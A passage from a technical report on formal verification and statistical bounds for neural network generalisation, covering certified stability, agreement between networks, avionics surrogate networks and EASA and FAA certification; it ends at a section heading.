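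The last term allows for the training examples falling in the cells in different proportions from future inputs. For any one group of cells, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the group's share of the examples can fall short of its true probability. Making this limit hold for all $2^K$ possible groups at once puts $K\ln 2$ inside the square root, just as covering $M$ weight settings put $\ln M$ there.

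If there are as many cells as examples, the last term is at least 1.18, so the bound allows every possible error rate. This happens as soon as $K$ exceeds about $0.72n$. Half of the term is actually enough, because only the cells that the sample underrepresents can make the true error higher than expected, and Xu and Mannor's term also counts the overrepresented ones. The smaller margin is

$$C\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

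With $K=n$ it still adds 59 percentage points. Better mathematics could not help much, because if $n$ examples fall at random into $n$ equally likely cells, about 37% of the cells stay empty, and nothing in the training data limits the loss in an empty cell.

### What a verifier can contribute

A proof that the network gives a constant answer throughout a box fits this bound well, even if the correct label changes inside the box. The team can define each cell as a box paired with a label. If the network answers "clear" throughout a box, its loss is 0 everywhere in the cell that pairs the box with "clear", and 1 everywhere in the cell that pairs it with "obstacle". Because the loss is constant in each cell, the training examples show how often the proved answer is wrong.

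For the small network in the first section, interval arithmetic proved the answer "clear" in 12 of 16 unit squares. Two labels make 32 cells. With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the smaller margin is 3.5 percentage points, and the true error is at most

$$\text{training error}+\text{share of examples in unproved squares}+3.5\%$$

This holds for whichever weights training produces. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 points for a held-out sample of the same size, so reusing the training data widens the margin, but not by much.

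The number of training examples needed rises quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing the range of each of five inputs into fifths makes 3,125 boxes, or 6,250 cells with two labels. Reducing Xu and Mannor's last term to 5 percentage points then takes about 3.5 million training examples, compared with 600 held-out tests for the same margin. A handwritten digit with 784 pixels has far too many boxes for any training set.

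### Local values in place of the worst cell

A single cell can also make the bound vacuous. When outputs are scored only as right or wrong, $\varepsilon(S)=1$ if any cell contains both a correctly classified training example and a misclassified input, however well the network does in the other cells.

Than and colleagues point out that even the best possible classifier can have this problem. Where two classes overlap, as when a handwritten mark could be a 1 or a 7, any classifier is sometimes wrong, so right and wrong answers share a cell. They say this holds for every finite division of the overlap. That is true when the cells depend only on the inputs, but cells that also separate the labels can avoid the problem, as in the example above.

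Their remedy is to weight each cell by its share of the training examples:

$$R\ \le\ \hat R_S+\sum_{i}\frac{n_i}{n}\,\varepsilon_i+\text{margin}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of training examples in cell $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest difference in loss within that cell. If the loss varies in only 5 of 100 equally filled cells, the sum is 0.05, while the worst-cell term is 1. The bound also applies to one given network and assumes nothing about the training procedure.

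They also give a version that uses the average difference in each cell instead of the largest, and one that replaces both the training error and the differences with the average loss in each cell, $a_i$. The main term in the second version is $\sum_i (n_i/n)\,a_i$.

The main experiment used 20 published image classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Than and colleagues chose 10,000 validation images at random as cell centres, used a clustering method to assign the training images to cells, and estimated the loss terms from all 50,000 validation images. These are the results for three of the networks, at 99% confidence.

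| Network | Measured error | Worst cell | Local worst case | Average difference | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 30.2% | 152.7% | 152.7% | 91.7% | 62.5% |
| ResNet152 V2 | 17.7% | 133.7% | 133.3% | 55.2% | 46.8% |
| Swin Transformer B V2 | 15.9% | 134.5% | 134.2% | 55.1% | 44.4% |

Weighting the cells barely helps if the bound still uses the worst case in each cell, because with about 128 training images per cell, nearly every cell contains both right and wrong answers. Both averaged versions of the bound stay below 100% for all 20 networks, and the networks with lower bounds tend to have higher accuracy.

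However, the validation images used in these averages could serve as a test set. If they count as a fresh sample, Hoeffding's inequality bounds ResNet18's error at 30.9%, half the best figure in its row. The average loss $a_i$ is also the true error within a cell, the kind of quantity the bound was meant to estimate.

Much of the remaining looseness comes from the margin. Than and colleagues use one by Kawaguchi and colleagues, which depends mainly on the number of cells that contain training examples. It is much better than the older method when the data occupy a few cells out of millions, but worse when they occupy most of the cells, as they do when the centres are real images. For ResNet18 it adds 31.5 percentage points. The smaller margin above adds 5.2, and using it instead would lower the last figure in the ResNet18 row from 62.5% to 36.2%.

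The choice of margin matters even more on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images. The table shows the local worst-case bound for a ResNet18 with a measured error of 5.8%. The second column includes the training error.

| Cells | Error plus local variation | Published margin | Total | Smaller margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
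| 500 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 1.10 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 1.22 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 2.30 | 2.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

With the published margin, the total never falls below 100%. With the smaller margin it falls to 54%, but this isn't a guarantee, because the local variation is estimated from sampled images. Comparing a few images can miss the largest difference in a cell, and with 10,000 cells, each contains only about one validation image.

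The average-loss version shows that such estimates can be misleading. For the same network and 100 cells, the published estimate of the main term is 0.01 and the margin is 0.018, which gives an upper bound of about 3%, but the measured error is almost twice that. Than and colleagues acknowledge that the main term tends to underestimate the true error and list the reliance on estimates as a limitation.

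A verifier could replace the estimates with proofs, but probably not for these cells. Each cell contains every image that is closer to its centre than to any other centre, including images that nobody would photograph. The network's answer almost certainly changes somewhere in each cell, so a sound verifier would have to report $\varepsilon_i=1$ for nearly every cell. Small boxes would be easier to verify, but there would be far too many of them.

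### Stability to a changed training example

A verifier can also examine the training procedure. Suppose we replace one training example with a fresh one and retrain. The second network was not trained on the removed example, so its loss on that example is a fair sample of its performance on new data. If the replacement changes the loss very little, the first network, which was trained on the example, must have almost the same loss on it. The gap between true error and training error, averaged over all examples and all training sets, is therefore no larger than the change in loss that one replacement can cause. This sensitivity to a replacement is called algorithmic stability.

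Uniform stability, the strictest form of stability, bounds how much the loss on any example can change when any one example in any training set is replaced. Finding this bound is usually intractable for neural networks. Earlier researchers either derived bounds by hand under assumptions about the loss and the learning rate, or estimated stability numerically without a guarantee.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, published in October, start from the training set the team actually has. They define its dataset-specific stability as

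$$\bar\epsilon(S)=\sup_{i,\,z',\,z}\big|\ell(A_S,z)-\ell(A_{S^{(i)}},z)\big|$$

$A_S$ is the network that the procedure produces from $S$, and $S^{(i)}$ is the same set with example $i$ replaced by $z'$. The $\sup$ is the largest change over all replacements and all examples $z$. A milder version averages the change over $z$ drawn from the operating distribution and takes the worst case only over replacements.

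### Training with intervals

To bound this quantity, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use Abstract Gradient Training, a method that Sosnin, Wicker and others developed to limit how much an attacker can influence a network by tampering with its training data. It applies interval arithmetic to the weights during training, in the same way that the verifiers in the first section apply it to inputs:

1. Fix the starting weights and every other random choice, so that only the data can vary.
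2. At each training step, compute a range for the gradient, the direction and size of the next weight adjustment. The range must allow for every current value of the weights and for any $k$ of the examples being different.
3. Update the lower and upper limit of each weight accordingly.
4. After the last step, run an example through the network with the weights as intervals, and read off the lowest and highest possible loss.

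Training has to clip the gradients, which means reducing any contribution above a fixed size to that size. Suppose there are 100 examples, each contributes between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ to the gradient of some weight, and the learning rate is 0.05. Replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most 0.002, so it moves the weight by at most 0.0001 in the first step. After that the weight is known only to within an interval, which widens the intervals for the gradients of the other 99 examples too, and the uncertainty accumulates. But even if all 100 examples change, the weight can't move more than 1 from its starting value in 200 steps.

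If the final intervals bound the loss on an example between 0.30 and 0.34, replacing up to $k$ training examples cannot change that loss by more than 0.04. The intervals may be wider than necessary, but they contain every network the procedure could have produced.

### From one training set to the average

A certificate for one training set says nothing about other sets the team might have drawn, and some of those may be much less stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker adapt a tool from differential privacy, the theory of how much a published result reveals about any one person's data. They define a smooth upper bound

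$$B_\beta^*(S)=\sup_{S^*}\ \epsilon(S^*)\,e^{-\beta d(S,S^*)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is either version of the stability, $d$ counts the examples in which the two training sets differ, and $\beta$ is a positive number fixed in advance. Every possible training set enters the formula, but distant ones count for less. With 500 examples and $\beta=1/\sqrt{500}$, a set that differs in 22 examples counts for about 37% of its value, and one that differs in all of them for almost nothing.

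Changing one example changes the logarithm of $B_\beta^*$ by at most $\beta$. A standard result, McDiarmid's inequality, then limits how far its value for the observed set can fall below the average. Theorem 1 states that, with confidence $1-\delta$ over the draw of the observed set,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R(A_S)-\hat R_S(A_S)\big]\ \le\ B_\beta^*(S_{\text{obs}})\,\exp\left(\beta\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac1\delta}+\frac{n\beta^2}{8}\right)$$

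With $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, the recommended default, the exponential factor is 3.85 at 95% confidence for any training set size. If the certified change is proportional to the number of replaced examples and inversely proportional to $n$, the whole bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as much data.

A few runs of the interval training can cover every number of replacements, because a range of weights that is valid for 50 replacements is also valid for fewer. One run must allow all the examples to change. It gives a finite range $M$ for the loss, which caps the change in loss wherever no better certificate exists. If there are 500 examples, $M=1$ and the largest other run allows 100 replacements, the cap contributes at most 0.044 to the bound, because the discount for sets at that distance is about 99%.

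### Results, and a comparison with testing

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tried the method on tasks with two classes. The run times are for 500 training examples, 100 training steps and 100 values of $k$.

| Task | Part trained | Training examples | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two interlocking crescents of points | Whole network | 25 to 3,200 | 2.6 seconds |
| Odd or even handwritten digits | Small network on 50 summary features | 500 | 2.6 seconds |
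| Animals or vehicles in ImageNet | Head on a fixed ResNet-18 | 500 | 2.5 seconds |
| Hate speech on Twitter | Head on a fixed language model | 500 | 2.0 seconds |

A head is a small network that turns another model's internal features into a final answer. Here the heads usually had a single layer of 16 hidden neurons. The language models were Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and their weights stayed fixed. The certificates therefore cover only the head's training and do not bound the effect of the data that trained the language model.

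Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker compare their bounds mainly with the analytical stability bounds of Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), numerical approximations of those bounds, and a data-dependent bound by Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018). They report that theirs are orders of magnitude tighter than the sound analytical bounds and competitive with the numerical approximations. On the crescents, Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound repeatedly fell below the actual gap, so it was not valid there. The analytical bounds also stop applying when the learning rate is too high, whereas the certificates remain valid.

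The certificates become looser with more layers and longer training, because the intervals keep widening. Stronger clipping makes the certificates tighter. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that a change that improves the certificate may make the procedure easier to verify without making the network generalise better.

A more basic problem is that the version used for images and text needs a labelled validation set to estimate the average certified change in loss. With 1,000 validation examples and 100 values of $k$, the correction for sampling error is at least 1.9% of the loss range $M$. The exponential factor raises this to at least 7.5%, even if the verifier finds that replacing a few examples changes nothing. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the same 1,000 examples gives a margin of 3.9% of $M$ for the network the team has, without interval training. The version that covers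 every possible example needs no validation set, but its bound depends on the worst example, which usually lies far from any real data.

These bounds also concern cross-entropy, a graded loss that rises as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. With two classes, a wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so if the average cross-entropy is 0.1, the error rate is at most about 14%.

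### The gap of one particular network

Theorem 1 bounds the average gap over all the training sets the team might have drawn, but not the gap for the network the team trained. If a procedure produces a gap of 20 percentage points from one training set in twenty and no gap from the others, its expected gap is only one point. Someone approving a single network needs to know whether it came from one of the bad training sets.

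Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker give an extension for this case and describe it as considerably looser. With confidence $1-\delta$, the gap between the network's true error and its training error is at most

$$\hat\gamma\left(1+\sqrt{2n\ln\frac1\delta}\right)+\hat M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat\gamma$ is the largest possible change in the loss on any one example when any or all of the training examples are replaced, and $\hat M$ is the range of the loss over all examples and all the resulting training sets.

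For 500 examples at 95% confidence, the first term is nearly 56 times $\hat\gamma$. If the loss ranges from 0 to 1, the bound can show a gap below 10 percentage points only if $\hat\gamma$ is below about 0.0008. The loss on every example would then be almost the same whatever data the network had trained on, so the network could hardly have learned anything. The extension is valid, but it can't give a useful guarantee for a trained network of this kind. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker suggest that sharper inequalities could tighten the bound, and leave this to future work.

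Certified stability is more useful for comparing training procedures or for limiting the influence of a few bad examples. A held-out test is a simpler way to estimate the error rate of one finished network, and it gives a tighter estimate.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

Held-out tests don't help when a network has to work in conditions for which nobody has labelled data. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan et al., 2024) proposes training several networks and keeping those that agree throughout the new domain. The method assumes that networks that work well make similar decisions and that the others fail in different ways. The paper calls this the "Karenina hypothesis", after the opening of *Anna Karenina*.

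For a pair of networks, the pairwise disagreement threshold is the smallest number $\alpha$ such that

$$|N_1(x)-N_2(x)|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ in the domain}$$

To find the threshold, Amir and colleagues join the two networks so that both receive the same input, then use a verifier to check whether their outputs can ever differ by at least a given amount. The threshold is at least that amount if they can, and smaller if they can't. By repeating the check and halving the remaining range each time, they can find the threshold to any desired precision. For two of the control tasks, they compare outputs only on inputs where both networks choose the same direction.

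Each network's disagreement score is its average threshold against all the others. The procedure removes the 25% of networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores among the rest, and repeats until the remaining scores are nearly equal or a set number of rounds has passed.

They tried this on four tasks, using networks that differed only in the random choices made during training and that all did well under the original conditions:

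- **Cartpole:** a cart has to balance a pole. Training used positions from −2.4 to 2.4, and the new domain extends from −10 to 10.
- **Mountain Car:** a car has to climb out of a valley. In the new domain it starts elsewhere, rolls backwards at first and has to climb further.
- **Aurora:** a controller sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Training began at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity, and the new domain allows up to 8 times.
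- **Arithmetic:** a network has to add the first two of ten numbers. Training used numbers from −10 to 10, and the new domain goes from −1,000 to 1,000.

The procedure kept no bad networks. The last column gives the probability that a random selection of the same number of networks would also include no bad ones.

| Task | Networks | Bad in the new domain | Kept | Chance of doing as well at random |
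|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 11 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 4 | 5 | 18% |
| Aurora | 16 | 9 | 3 | 6.3% |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8.3% |

Random choices would succeed on all four tasks about once in 59,000 attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the arithmetic task was easier than it looks because the ten candidates were the five best and five worst of 50, with no borderline cases.

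Proving the thresholds took a lot of computation. Cartpole needed 48,000 verifier queries, each of which finished within 12 hours. Aurora, which has 30 inputs, needed 24,000 queries, 12 of which timed out.

Methods that need less computation than verification were less reliable. A gradient attack, which adjusts an input step by step to increase the difference between two networks, found the same threshold as the verifier for 56 of 120 Cartpole pairs and 38 of 120 Mountain Car pairs. Selecting networks by those thresholds kept bad ones in both tasks. Selecting them by comparing their outputs on 1,000 random inputs kept the same three Cartpole networks as verification did, but sometimes kept bad ones for Mountain Car and Aurora. Amir and colleagues also measured how much the outputs varied within every possible trio of Cartpole networks on 10,000 random inputs, and the trio with the least variation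 included a bad network.

The proved thresholds hold for every input in the domain, whatever the operating distribution. In another Aurora experiment, the networks the procedure had removed also did badly under other distributions over the same domain. But a small threshold proves only that two networks agree, and both may be wrong.

### When networks share the same error

Networks that differ only in their random choices are trained on the same data, so they can learn the same mistake from it. This is easy to calculate in a variation on the arithmetic task.

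Suppose the correct output is still $x_1+x_2$, but in the training data the third number always equals the second. The data then can't distinguish $x_1+x_2$ from $x_1+x_3$. A purely linear model that starts with all weights at zero and trains by gradient descent will split the weight evenly and learn

$$x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3$$

which is exactly right on all the training data. In the new domain, where the numbers vary independently from −1,000 to 1,000, it can be wrong by 1,000. Any two such models still agree perfectly, so their threshold is zero.

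Suppose that 12 of 16 models have learned this formula, and the other four started from different weights and have learned the correct one. The threshold between a correct model and a wrong one is 1,000. Each wrong model disagrees with four of the other 15, so its score is 267. Each correct model disagrees with 12 of them, so its score is 800. The procedure removes the four models with the highest scores, which are the correct ones. The remaining 12 agree completely, and the procedure stops.

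The hypothesis is most plausible when the training data do not determine how a network behaves in the new domain, so that each failing network extrapolates differently. That may be why it worked on the four tasks. It is least plausible when the data lead every network to make the same mistake, for example because a labelling error affected all night images or a hazard never appeared in training. For the same reason, Littlewood and Rushby did not multiply the failure rates of the two reactor protection systems.

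Agreement can support a stronger claim if one of the networks is known to be accurate. If $f(x)$ is the true value, then on every input in the domain

$$|N_1(x)-f(x)|\ \le\ \alpha+|N_2(x)-f(x)|$$

A team that compresses a well-tested network can use this to bound the error of the smaller version. For a classifier, a proof that both versions always give the same answer shows that they have the same error rate, so all the evidence about the original's error rate also applies to the smaller version. The team still needs independent evidence that the original is accurate.

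### The methods compared

| Method | What the verifier establishes | What the method assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness within cells | The loss varies little within each cell | Independent training examples, cells fixed in advance, far fewer cells than examples | An upper bound on the true error of the trained network |
| Certified stability | How much the loss can change when up to $k$ training examples change | Independent training examples, fixed random choices, a finite certified loss range | An upper bound on the average gap between true error and training error over possible training sets |
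| Certified stability, extended to one network | How much the loss can change when the whole training set changes | The same | An upper bound on that network's gap between true error and training error, too loose to be useful |
| Agreement between networks | The largest difference between two networks' outputs in a domain | Networks that fail do so in different ways | A choice of networks, with no bound on their error rate |

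## Avionics functions with few inputs

Avionics engineers often have an algorithm or table that gives the right answer but needs too much memory or computing time to use on board. They can train a small network, called a surrogate, to imitate this reference function, then check the network against it.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) points out that such functions don't strictly need machine learning, since alternatives exist. But these are also the cases where engineers may be able to show that a network does nothing unintended. The inputs are a few sensor readings, each with a known minimum and maximum, so a verifier has some chance of checking the whole operational design domain.

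*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes Recommended Cruise Level, a neural network that suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. The network belongs to Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics maker where Cofer works. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation.

### Proving an error limit region by region

Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a method from Collins for networks that approximate functions with few inputs:

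1. Divide the input space into regions.
2. For each region, state the property that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point.
3. Try to prove each property with a solver based on abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval propagation.
4. Where a proof fails, sample or generate new data there, divide the region more finely and try again. Heuristics guide the splitting so that it needs as little new data as possible.

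Clavière reports that Collins used the method to verify the generalisation of a neural network in an avionics function. "Generalisation" here means that the error stays within a limit at every point in a region, including points between the training examples, so the guarantee holds without a confidence level.

To turn a proved output range into an error limit, a team can again combine a known true value at the centre of a region with a limit on how fast the true function $f$ varies. Suppose the solver proves that the output of the network $h$ stays between $a$ and $b$ throughout a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r_j$, and that $f$ changes by at most $L_j$ per unit of input $j$. Then for every $x$ in the box

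$$|h(x)-f(x)|\ \le\ \max\big(b-f(c),\ f(c)-a\big)+\sum_j L_j r_j$$

Clavière's summary gives no figures, but a made-up example with one input is small enough to check by hand. Let the true function be $f(x)=x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, where its slope is at most 2, and let the network be

$$h(x)=0.5x+\max(0,\ x-0.5)$$

The error must be at most 0.25 everywhere. We start with the whole interval as one region, calculate the true value at the centre of each region we try, and halve every region that fails.

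| Width of regions | Tried | Proved | Share of the domain proved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1/8 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 1/16 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The proof uses 19 data points and ends with ten regions. The smallest lie between 0.625 and 0.875, where the network's output rises steeply and its error is near its maximum. The network's largest actual error is 0.0625, a quarter of the permitted value. Most of the splitting is needed because the bound is loose, since it assumes that the network's output and the true value could move in opposite directions across a region.

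We need less data when we know more about the true function. If we know that $f$ never falls as $x$ rises, its values at the two ends of a region limit it everywhere in between, and we don't need a slope. Six data points and five regions are then enough to prove the same requirement. Many physical relationships have this form. For example, a heavier aircraft burns more fuel at a given speed and altitude.

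If the requirement were an error of at most 0.06, the refinement would never finish. The network's error exceeds that limit between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.8, and halving regions there would only locate more precisely where the network fails. The violation would show up in the data by the second round, which includes the point 0.25, where the error is 0.0625.

### How many inputs is few

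If each input's range needs 16 divisions, the number of regions is 16 raised to the power of the number of inputs. The last column assumes one call to the reference function per region, with each call taking ten milliseconds on one computer.

| Inputs | Regions | Time to generate the data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 11 minutes |
| 6 | 16.8 million | 47 hours |
| 8 | 4.3 billion | 16 months |

Refining only where a proof fails reduces these figures, but it doesn't change how they grow. For fatigue analysis, Airbus engineers have a surrogate network that computes 81 stresses from 216 load values. Even halving each input's range would make about $10^{65}$ regions, so the engineers verify local stability instead. This is a form of local robustness, and it doesn't limit the error.

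The limit $L$ on the true function's slope is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Cofer's list of techniques includes analysing a network's gradient to bound its outputs between data points, but this doesn't limit the slope of the true function. Using the steepest slope between neighbouring data points as $L$ isn't safe either, since the function may be steeper somewhere between them. A sound limit has to come from the physics or from analysing the reference algorithm.

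Some functions have no such limit because their outputs jump. For example, a recommended cruise level might change by 2,000 feet when the aircraft's weight passes a certain value. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so it must be wrong by at least 1,000 feet somewhere near that weight, and refinement cannot give a smaller error bound for any region that contains the jump.

A team could avoid the problem by having the network predict the fuel needed at each level and leaving the choice of level to ordinary code. If every fuel prediction is within $e$ of the truth, the chosen level needs at most $2e$ more fuel than the best one. The system may still choose a different level from the reference algorithm, but only when the two levels need similar amounts of fuel.

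For the simplest functions, Cofer suggests rounding every input to the nearest point on a fixed grid before it reaches the network. Only finitely many inputs are then possible, so engineers can test them all without a verifier. The remaining error comes from the rounding, and the same slope limit bounds it. In the example above, eight grid points are enough to prove an error of at most 0.25. A network used this way is a compressed table, which still serves the original purpose of saving memory.

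### What is left for statistics

Once every region of the domain has a proof, the rate at which the network exceeds its permitted error is zero there, however often each input occurs. Nobody has to know the operating distribution or estimate the probability mass of the verified region.

Statistics can still estimate the average error, which may be far below the proved maximum. In the example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average error is about 0.042, a sixth of the proved limit. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has told companies that it expects requirements for the "expected error", a statistical measurement, and for the level of confidence in the output.

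The proof also makes this estimate more precise. The margin in Hoeffding's bound for a graded loss is proportional to the largest possible loss, $C$. Without a proof, we know only that the output and the truth in the example both lie between 0 and 1, so $C=1$, and 1,000 tests give a margin of 0.0387 at 95% confidence. With the proved limit, $C=0.25$ and the margin is 0.0097. Reaching that margin by testing alone would take 16,000 tests.

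Unlike the methods in earlier sections, this use of a proof doesn't require a region without errors, and the team can find the proof after seeing the test results. The largest loss is a fixed property of the network and the true function, so any bound the team proves on it is valid regardless of the sample.

Two other quantities need evidence from operation. One is how often inputs leave the domain, for instance because a sensor fails. With a few scalar inputs, a range check can catch every value outside its limits, but not a wrong value within them. The other is the accuracy of the reference function. If that function relies on a wind forecast, a network that matches it perfectly will reproduce its errors when the forecast is wrong.

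### Regions without a proof

A proof may fail in a region because the bound is too loose, the limit on the true function is too generous, or the network is wrong there. More data can help to tell these cases apart, since a single true value that differs from the output by more than the threshold shows that the network is wrong. Cofer gives an example from a collision-avoidance network built by Boeing, which he and two colleagues analysed with the verifier Marabou. They found that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

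After such a discovery, engineers can retrain the network and repeat the proofs. If the failures are confined to a few boxes, engineers can instead keep the network and exclude those boxes. A program then checks whether the inputs fall in an excluded box and, if they do, uses stored reference values or gives the pilot no recommendation. For more complicated functions, Collins has demonstrated a monitor that assesses the network's avoidance plan and can switch to a backup planner.

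The remaining option is to test inside the unproved boxes, as described earlier for tests outside a verified region. Suppose that, according to flight records, 1% of operating inputs fall in those boxes. If 3,000 random operating inputs from the boxes produce no failure, the overall rate of excessive errors is at most one in 100,000 at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a billion takes about 30 million failure-free tests. Labelling that many road-camera images would be a huge project, but here the reference function supplies the correct answers. At ten milliseconds each, this takes three and a half days on one computer.

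A proof for every region holds for any distribution of inputs inside the domain, including the one an airline creates by opening a new route. Without a proof, showing an error rate of one in a billion takes three billion tests, which a hundred computers could run in the same three and a half days. But those tests also need a model of the operating distribution accurate to about one part in a billion, which is much harder to obtain than the computing time.

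Airbus (2022) used a statistical approach for a network that predicts braking distance. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, so the aim was a surrogate that almost never falls below the reference function. The engineers had 544,000 samples for training, 181,000 for calibration and 181,000 for testing. A network trained in the ordinary way had a mean squared error of 5.3 but underestimated the distance in 55% of the tests. A version trained with a different loss function and shifted upwards underestimated it in at most one test in 100,000. However, its mean squared error was 94, so its typical error was about four times as large as the first network's.

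Airbus guarantees that the probability of an underestimate is at most four in 10,000, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the sample was misleading. The guarantee assumes nothing about the network or the reference function, but its bound may be higher than necessary. If the test samples played no part in training or in setting the shift, the exact binomial bound at the same confidence is about 1.3 in 10,000. Even that is far above the rates that aviation allows for serious failures. The high confidence level accounts for some of this gap, but at 95% confidence the same tests would still allow about one underestimate in 40,000.

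### Estimating the remaining life of a bearing

Industry has also tried formal methods where no reference function exists. In April 2023 EASA and Collins published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a report on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so it doesn't affect the aircraft in flight.

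Cofer's outline of the project assigns the data to statistics and the network to formal methods. Statistical tests checked the quality of the data, and verifiers checked three properties:

- **Stability:** a small disturbance of an input near the training data causes only a small change in the estimate.
- **Robustness:** the network behaves acceptably for inputs near the boundary of its domain.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in only one direction as a given input rises. An engineer might require, for example, that more severe wear never lengthens the estimated life.

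None of these properties limits the error. A bearing's true remaining life also depends on its later use and on hidden flaws, so no formula gives it, and nobody can state the kind of error limit that Clavière's method proves. Engineers have to estimate the accuracy from bearings that have been run until they failed, and they would need enough of them for an ordinary test-set bound.

EASA concludes that verification tools need further development before they can handle larger networks. Stability proofs for the bearing estimator are still useful, because maintenance staff would soon stop trusting an estimate that changed by hundreds of hours whenever a sensor reading fluctuated slightly.

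### What regulators ask for

In objective LM-04 of its *Concept Paper*, EASA asks applicants for quantifiable generalisation bounds. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, write that the evidence typically combines extensive testing with theoretical analysis, such as complexity measures or robustness guarantees. If that reading is right, EASA would consider an argument that combines proof and test data. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues don't explain how to combine the two into one figure, and listing test results and proofs separately doesn't provide a bound.

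For a network with few inputs, a team could answer LM-04 with a proved limit on the error for most of the domain, a tested error rate for the unproved boxes and an estimate of how often inputs fall in those boxes. Together, these would also measure coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can run all of a network's code, so the usual coverage measure for flight software, the share of the code that the tests have run, doesn't help here.

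The FAA's list of expectations divides in a similar way. Region-by-region proofs can address the model's sensitivity to changes in its input and whether the data cover the domain of valid inputs, while expected error and level of confidence call for sampling. The FAA has gone further than EASA in one respect, by agreeing with Collins on how the Recommended Cruise Level network can show compliance. The evidence Collins submitted at the start of that process described the network and its domain, the data and training, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention any formal proof in that evidence. Aircraft developers grade functions by the consequences of a failure, from level A (most severe) to level E (no effect on safety). This function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

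EASA will not at first accept applications in which a machine-learning component includes items at level A or B, and it restricts developers to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. In 2023, Cofer proposed instead to allow simple networks at every level, including A, if they have a few well-defined numerical inputs and the developer justifies the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Networks that process images would not yet qualify.

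His boundary fits the evidence better. A complete proof for a network with six inputs is stronger evidence than any test campaign for a camera network, yet EASA's rule excludes both kinds of network from the most critical functions. EASA is also cautious because nobody has much experience operating such networks, and a proof can't provide that experience.

### Research and rules in progress

EASA has tried to make LM-04 more practical through MLEAP, a research project it launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), EASA's announcement of the final report, gives its three subjects as the guarantee of generalisation, the representativeness of data and the robustness of models. The consortium assessed methods and tools on complex aviation examples. EASA's slides on the project report a notable lack of tools for checking whether data are complete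 and representative, which matters for any argument that combines proof and testing.

MLEAP's results feed into EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742, which is still in progress. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) dates the proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness to 10 November 2025. In June 2026, the agency also published a proposed third issue of the *Concept Paper*, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous operations, with comments due by 12 August (consultation notice, EASA, 2026). In the conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they verified that a model meets its generalisation and robustness properties, but does not specify what form the answer should take.

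Industry is writing its own standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to slides from the joint committee, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue is limited to supervised learning without adaptation in service, and to functions up to level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", a view that would suit proofs of an error limit. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process more than evaluation of the finished model.

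The committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Neither ED-324 nor the EASA proposals therefore give applicants a settled rule to follow. The international standards for neural network robustness also cover the two kinds of evidence separately, with formal methods in part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 and statistical methods in part 3. EUROCAE plans a companion report on use cases for June 2027, and a worked example of an argument that combines both kinds of evidence would fit there.

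## Camera images and language models

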